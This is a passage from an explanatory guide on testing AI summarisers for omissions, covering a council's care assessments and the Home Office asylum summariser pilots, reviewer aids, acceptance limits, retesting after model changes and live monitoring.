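The researchers' main result is that coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% without flags to 79.0% with them, while review time stayed at about 11 minutes. But an omission counted as covered whenever CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians did not highlight a third of the omissions that CARE flagged, which is 18.7% of all omissions. They may have seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already flagged, or they may have disagreed that it mattered.

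The clinicians' own detection is a better measure of what people noticed, and it rose by 9.9 percentage points. Chance would produce a rise at least that large about one time in 12 (p = 0.08). All three clinicians improved, but one went from 70% to 71% and another from 20% to 33%. The gap between clinicians was larger than the effect of the flags, so a council should not assume that one careful reviewer's results apply to other reviewers.

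The least encouraging result is that editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags, according to GPT-5's check of 70 edited summaries. The flags may have drawn attention to more omissions without leading the clinicians to put more facts back. No clinician scored the final summaries, so this remains uncertain.

The three clinicians were also co-authors of the paper, and the flags came from an earlier version of CARE. That version flagged 56.7% of the omissions, far fewer than the current version does, but it gave clinicians less to read. The study therefore doesn't show how much the current version would help, or whether reviewers would tolerate flags on most of a long record.

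Many flags will be wrong, or at least open to dispute. Only 17.7% of the flagged sentences in the study were true omissions according to GPT-5's labels, though the figure for the clinicians' own highlights was no higher (15.2%). Reviewers may also disagree about which flags to accept. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

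### Links, checklists and the person concerned

CARE needs labelled documents and technical staff, which many councils lack. Simpler aids include links to the source, a fixed checklist, and letting the person concerned read the summary. Bedi and colleagues tested none of these in their reviewer study, and the evidence for them is indirect.

**Links** from the summary to the record can also help a reviewer find omissions. The software could shade every passage that the summary draws on, leaving the reviewer to read the rest. In Bedi and colleagues' labels for a sample of discharge notes, GPT-5 found that the summary did not convey 1,344 of 1,808 sentences (74%), but only 279 of those were important. At those rates, a reviewer would have to read three-quarters of the record, and about four in five of those sentences would not matter. This is manageable for the record of a short home visit,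 and the software does not have to judge what is important.

**A checklist** gives the reviewer specific questions about hardship and risk. The council's might include:

- living alone, or losing a carer
- falls, and how long the person waited for help
- going without food, heating or medicine
- fear of someone, unexplained injuries or control over money
- self-harm or not wanting to live
- a carer who is exhausted or unwell

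For each item, the reviewer should search the record first and then check whether the summary conveys what they found. If they start with the summary and it doesn't mention money, they may assume the person has no money problems.

There is some reason to expect a fixed list of facts to check to help reviewers find omissions. Model judges detected more omissions when researchers gave them specific facts to check, and a standard card made poor hospital sign-outs less common. But neither result shows that a list helps human reviewers, because the first tested models and the second tested people writing sign-outs. A fixed list misses anything nobody thought to include, and staff may tick the boxes without opening the record.

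**The person concerned** can notice omissions that no reviewer could find, such as something they said that was never recorded. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England reports errors by ambient scribes in medical notes (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Patients often spot these errors themselves, according to *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026), which also describes the need for a proper way to report and correct them. However, wrong drug names are alterations rather than omissions, and neither article gives a rate at which patients notice omissions.

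Guillaud also cites an expert's view that scribes are more likely to make errors when several people take part in a consultation, or when the patient has a complicated history or speaks little English. So some of the patients whose notes are most likely to be wrong may also find them hardest to check. They might need a translated summary, or someone to read the summary aloud and ask what is missing.

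Sharing the summary can also put someone in danger. If a woman has told a social worker that she is afraid of her son, the council should not post a summary saying so to the home they share. Some people may also understate their needs. Mrs Calder, who said she was "managing fine", might be too embarrassed to point out that the summary omits her six hours on the floor. The council should use the person's corrections in addition to its own check, and record disagreements separately from missing facts.

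### Testing the aids

The council can compare these aids using the summaries with planted omissions that it prepared to test the model judge. Suppose 12 social workers who have never met the people concerned each review 20 summaries, 15 with a planted omission and 5 without. Each reviewer uses each aid on five summaries, and the council randomly assigns the aids and the order. Nobody sees two versions of the same record. This gives 45 planted omissions for each aid.

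| Method | Omissions the reviewer noticed, of 45 | Omissions the reviewer restored, of 45 | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and summary only | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Shaded links | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Checklist | 25 | 23 | 14 |
| CARE flags | 27 | 18 | 12 |

The council counts an omission as noticed only if the reviewer marks it, so ignored flags don't count. In these invented results, reviewers notice the most omissions with flags but restore the most facts to the summary with the checklist. The number of facts restored matters more because officials will read the corrected summary.

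The checklist's lead over the unaided review (23 against 14) is not yet conclusive. Even if the reviews were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in 19. The council should repeat the comparison with more reviewers before adding three minutes to every check. It should also count hardship and practical facts separately, and measure how often reviewers report an omission in the summaries that have none.

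Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably search harder than they do on a busy day. To measure how they perform in ordinary work, the council can take a random sample of summaries that staff have already corrected and check them against lists of facts made from the records. If the original drafts lacked 60 critical facts and the corrected versions still lack 45, the reviewers restored a quarter of the missing facts.

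## Reporting the result and judging someone else's evaluation

The council now has figures for its tool, its model judge and its reviewers. Councillors, charities and the people described in the summaries took no part in the tests, so they need enough detail to decide whether the figures justify using the tool. Readers can look for the same details when judging other organisations' evaluations, including the one the Home Office published for its asylum interview summariser.

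### What the report should state

The council could set out its results as follows. Most of the figures come from its earlier tests.

| Item | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an adult qualifies for care, how much and how soon |
| Records | 200 completed assessments, drawn at random, with none left out for length |
| Fact list and rubric | 30 facts per record, listed before anyone saw a summary; 6 graded critical; rubric attached |
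| Review instruction | A fact counts as conveyed only if a reader would learn it from the summary alone; two raters and an adjudicator |
| Tool | Product and model version, full prompt, limit of 100 words |
| Critical facts omitted | 60 of 1,200 (5%), with another 48 softened |
| Summaries lacking a critical fact | 48 of 200 (24%, 95% interval 19% to 30%) |
| Added or altered content | Found in 9 summaries, counted separately |
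| By topic | 7.8% of critical hardship and distress facts omitted, 3.0% of medical ones |
| By group | 6.5% of critical facts omitted when the record describes a woman, 5.0% when it describes a man |
| Suspected abuse or neglect | 20 of 50 summaries lack a critical fact (40%) |
| Human comparison | Social workers omitted 60 of 600 critical facts (10%); the tool's previous version omitted 84 (14%) |

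A press officer could misuse the last row by comparing the current version's 5% with the social workers' 10% and claiming that the tool omits half as much. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 10% comes from only 100 of the 200 records and the supplier has rewritten the tool's instructions since that comparison. The council should calculate the current version's rate on the same 100 records and state whether the supplier saw any of them before the rewrite.

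A quick way to judge any evaluation is to check whether it reports enough to work out how many people's summaries lacked a critical fact. Neither an average quality score nor a percentage without a denominator is enough.

The council can't publish real assessments, but it could publish 20 invented ones with their fact lists, summaries and labels. Outsiders could then see how strictly the raters judged.

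### The Home Office's pilots

The Home Office tested its summariser in two eight-week pilots, in May–June and September–October 2024. (A third pilot, which ended in December, tested a separate tool that searches country policy.) In the first, 60 caseworkers used the summariser and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, in two offices. The department chose those offices because they were available.

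Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker did. According to the Home Office, the specialists judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or missing information and removed them from the pilot. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

The 9% figure does not separate omissions from false statements, so readers cannot tell which were more common. It also does not grade errors by severity, so a wrong date could count the same as a missing account of torture. The department could have adapted the scale it already had in Calibre, its system for checking asylum decisions. Calibre grades errors as minor, significant (which includes serious omissions) or critical (which makes the outcome unreliable). *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), sets out the definitions.

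The 9% is low compared with published research. When GPT-4 summarised emergency notes in San Francisco, 47% of the summaries omitted something relevant, and those notes were far shorter than many asylum transcripts. The Home Office's tool may be better, but the specialists may also have applied a lenient standard or looked mainly for false statements. The evaluation does not describe their instructions, mention a fact list or state how many summaries they checked. If the 334 logged cases were those left after the specialists' removals, the tool produced about 367 summaries and the specialists removed about 33.

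Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps. The Home Office refused a freedom of information request about the pilot evaluation, and the Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in June 2026. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) cites exemptions for policy-making and for information others had provided in confidence.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of users (six of the 26 who answered the survey) were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. Eleven (42%) thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information. Another six people answered after the second pilot, but the researchers left out their responses because there were too few. These numbers are small, but the doubts were about summaries that specialists had already approved.

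### The test of decision quality

The evaluation concludes that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse. Reviewers used Calibre to check a sample of decisions from both groups and found that similar proportions from each group were "sustained". The evaluation does not define "sustained" or give the sample size.

Even a check of every case could have missed serious harm. Tuckett gives Calibre scores for April 2024 to March 2025, a period that includes the pilots, and 51% of the sampled decisions were satisfactory. With that baseline, checking all 334 and 95 cases would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 16 percentage points or more. If "sustained" means only that the outcome was probably right, the baseline is 93%, and the check could reliably have detected only a fall of about ten points or more. A fall of that size would more than double the share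 of wrong outcomes.

The pilots also tested decisions only on summaries that specialists had approved. Specialists now check only a small sample of the summaries caseworkers receive. The finding about decision quality therefore doesn't cover the tool as the department uses it today.

Three barristers made a more basic objection in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). They argued that because caseworkers have to assess the material facts of a claim, a test of quality should measure whether the summaries kept those facts. This would also have been more practical, because comparing decisions takes hundreds of cases in each group, whereas checking the summaries against lists of material facts from the same few hundred transcripts would have given a usable omission rate.

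The evaluation had some strengths. It used a comparison group, published an unflattering error rate and acknowledged that the pilots were small and relied on caseworkers' own reports. It also recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring its accuracy afterwards.

### The argument about human control

Ministers have answered concerns about accuracy partly by pointing to the role of caseworkers. On 20 April 2026, Norris repeated the pilot's error figures and added that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had agreed the methods. On 28 April, Norris told Parliament that nobody can use the tool to decide a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted. The summariser had gone live on 27 April, but its own arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out".

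Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to check a summary against the transcript, and that the summary shapes what they see before they decide. Both accounts can be correct, because caseworkers can be required to read the evidence without being required to compare it with the summary. The practical question is whether they read the whole transcript attentively.

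The time saving is the best clue to whether caseworkers read the summary in place of the transcript. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to about 49. Illingworth argues that the tool saves this time only to the extent that the summary replaces reading the transcript. Open Rights Group's legal opinion likewise suggests that caseworkers rely on the summaries, since otherwise the tool would have little purpose.

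Another possible explanation is that the summary helped caseworkers read the full transcript faster. They told the Home Office that it refreshed their memory and showed them the basis of the claim, which may have had that effect. The pilot data aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations, because caseworkers logged their own cases and the evaluation has no data on which pages they opened.

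None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt the summary had influenced their decisions, but omissions they never noticed could have misled them. Their working conditions also make careful reading less likely. In Tuckett's July 2025 survey, 211 of 252 decision-makers (84%) said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and five said managers prioritised quality.

The barristers also argue that the present practice is probably unlawful. They say claimants have a right to know that a model is summarising their interview and to see the summary, and that a decision based on a summary that left out relevant facts could be open to challenge. The barristers are Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, according to *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* from EIN, a British immigration law information service. Their opinion is legal argument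 commissioned by a campaign organisation, and it does not bind any court.

### Results since the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries. At the first review, 45 (22%) failed, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group concludes that error rates are higher than in the pilot.

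That comparison is uncertain because the pass mark may have changed. Illingworth quotes the department's rule that a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a low relevance score. A summary could therefore omit the reason the police were looking for an applicant and still pass. Reviewers might reject some summaries with large omissions as not useful, but the published totals don't show how many.

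The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, so Open Rights Group's further objection, that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, is weaker than it sounds. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the 95% interval around the 15% is 11% to 20%, whether the department produced 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But 203 summaries are too few to compare nationalities and languages or to find rare but grave omissions. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) had already pointed out that nobody outside the department knows how the pilot's errors were distributed across such groups.

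There is little evidence that the tool has sped up the system. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing and priorities also affect that number, so the fall does not show that the tool slowed decision-making.

The summariser was still in use in late October 2026. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend it and commission an independent audit. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the borders inspector had asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics, but had not confirmed that the tools would be included. The Home Office told WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations. The inspectorate recalled its earlier finding that one tool's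 reliability was "varied". That was the policy search tool, and only 6 of the 252 decision-makers in the inspectorate's survey had used the summariser.

### Setting the limit before the test

Open Rights Group's legal opinion notes that no accepted benchmark exists for how accurate such a tool must be, so the council has to set its own limit, and it should do so before anyone sees a result. Once the council has paid for a tool and learned that 24% of its summaries lack a critical fact, people will be tempted to find reasons why 24% is acceptable.

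The limit on omissions depends on what officials read now. If they read a social worker's summary, the council could require the tool to omit no more than social workers do. If they read the full record, as asylum caseworkers are supposed to, matching a human summary is not enough, because any critical fact the tool omits is one they might otherwise have seen.

The group that agrees the limit should see it expressed as a number of people. If the council makes 2,000 assessments a year, setting a limit of 10% means accepting that up to 200 people will have a summary that lacks a critical fact. The group should include officials who make the decisions, the council's safeguarding lead, and people who receive care or their advocates. The supplier and the managers responsible for savings can give evidence but should not choose the limit. A named senior officer should then sign and publish the limit.

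The council also needs a rule for handling uncertainty, such as accepting a tool only if the whole 95% interval lies below the limit. With a limit of 10% and 200 records, a tool would pass if no more than 11 summaries lacked a critical fact, because with 12 the interval reaches 10.2%. The council's tool fails under this rule because 48 of its summaries lacked a critical fact.

This rule is strict enough that a tool whose true rate of flawed summaries is 5% would fail about three times in ten. With 800 records, the same tool would almost always pass, because up to 63 flawed summaries would be allowed. Under this rule, a small test disadvantages the supplier, who can ask for a larger one, rather than the people whose care depends on the summaries.

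The council should set separate limits for records of suspected abuse or neglect, for records of hardship and distress, and for the gap between groups, because a tool could meet a single overall limit on average while doing badly on one of these. For omissions of a threat to life, it should state the highest rate it would accept, since no sample can confirm a rate of zero.

### When not to use a summary

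The council should not use the tool on any kind of record for which the tool failed to meet the limit or that nobody tested. On the council's figures, this rules out cases of suspected abuse or neglect. Until the council has tested them, it would also rule out interviews through an interpreter and files much longer than those in the test.

A summary is also unsuitable if the official lacks the time or access to read the record before making a decision that is hard to reverse, such as refusing asylum or removing a child. An omission may go unnoticed until the person has left the country or the child has been moved.

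Other decisions depend on exact words. A caseworker judging whether an applicant's account is consistent needs to see how the applicant answered the same question on page 8 and on page 40. A summary that merges the two answers removes that evidence. Open Rights Group's legal opinion suggests software that labels the transcript instead, for example by listing the paragraphs that mention torture. The caseworker would then read the applicant's own words, but the index could still miss a paragraph, so it would need its own test against a fact list.

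### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, template and word limit that was tested. According to Illingworth, the Home Office has publicly described its summariser's model only as "a Large Language Model". Open Rights Group called it GPT-4 in January 2026 and GPT-4o in October. If the model changed between the pilots and the rollout, the 9% figure from the pilots doesn't apply to the tool that was rolled out.

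Open Rights Group also warns that the department reaches the model through a Microsoft service that regularly replaces model versions, so the tool's behaviour could change without the department knowing. The council's contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. Suppliers eventually retire old models, so the council should also keep its 200 records and fact lists ready for another test.

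Suppose the supplier moves to a new model, and the council runs both versions on the same records.

| Critical facts | Old version omits | New version omits | Restored | Newly lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (700) | 21 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Hardship or distress (500) | 39 | 48 | 19 | 28 |
| All (1,200) | 60 | 54 | 36 | 30 |

The total falls from 60 to 54, which a supplier could present as an improvement. The new version omits fewer medical facts, and a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would be very unlikely by chance. But it omits nine more facts about hardship or distress. A split as uneven as 28 to 19 would occur by chance in about one test in four, so the council can't be sure that the new version is worse on these facts. The council should test more records that contain them before switching.

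The council should also run each version twice. In its test for gender bias, about 6% of the critical facts appeared in only one of two summaries of the same text. At that rate, about 70 of the 1,200 facts would change between two runs of an unchanged tool, so the 66 changes in the table don't by themselves show that the new model behaves differently.

### Checking summaries in live use

Officials will eventually give the tool records unlike those in the test, so the council needs to keep sampling its summaries. Each month it could check 50 random ones against fact lists, using the original rubric. The council's marking form should require markers to fail any summary that lacks a critical fact, which the Home Office's form does not.

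Suppose a later version of the tool passed with 5% of its summaries lacking a critical fact. If that rate holds, a monthly sample of 50 would contain seven or more flawed summaries in fewer than one month in 80, so seven is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The sample would reach that trigger in 97% of months if the rate jumped to 24%, but in only 23% of months if it rose to 10%. The council should therefore also combine results over several months. It should decide in advance who can switch the tool off and at what omission rate.

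Staff complaints cannot replace sampling. Illingworth found that a Home Office inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. In a sample of only 203 summaries, specialists failed 30 at second review, so caseworkers probably report very few of the faulty summaries they receive.

### A way to correct the record

People should know that a model will summarise their record, and should see the summary before the decision unless sharing it would put them in danger. They also need enough time to get advice, which would use up some of the time the tool saves. But asylum claimants can already correct the record of their interview, so the Home Office could send the summary with that record.

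The summary, the record or both may need correcting. If Mrs Calder points out that the summary omits her six hours on the floor, the council needs to correct the summary and make sure the official sees the new version. If the social worker never wrote the six hours down, the council needs to correct the record too, or the next summary will also omit them. Copies may have gone to a hospital or a care agency, so the council should keep a list of who received each summary.

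Some omissions will emerge only after the decision. A different official should then reconsider the case with the missing fact restored. The council should also search for similar omissions in other summaries from the same version of the tool, because the people described in those summaries may not have noticed the omissions or may be afraid to complain.
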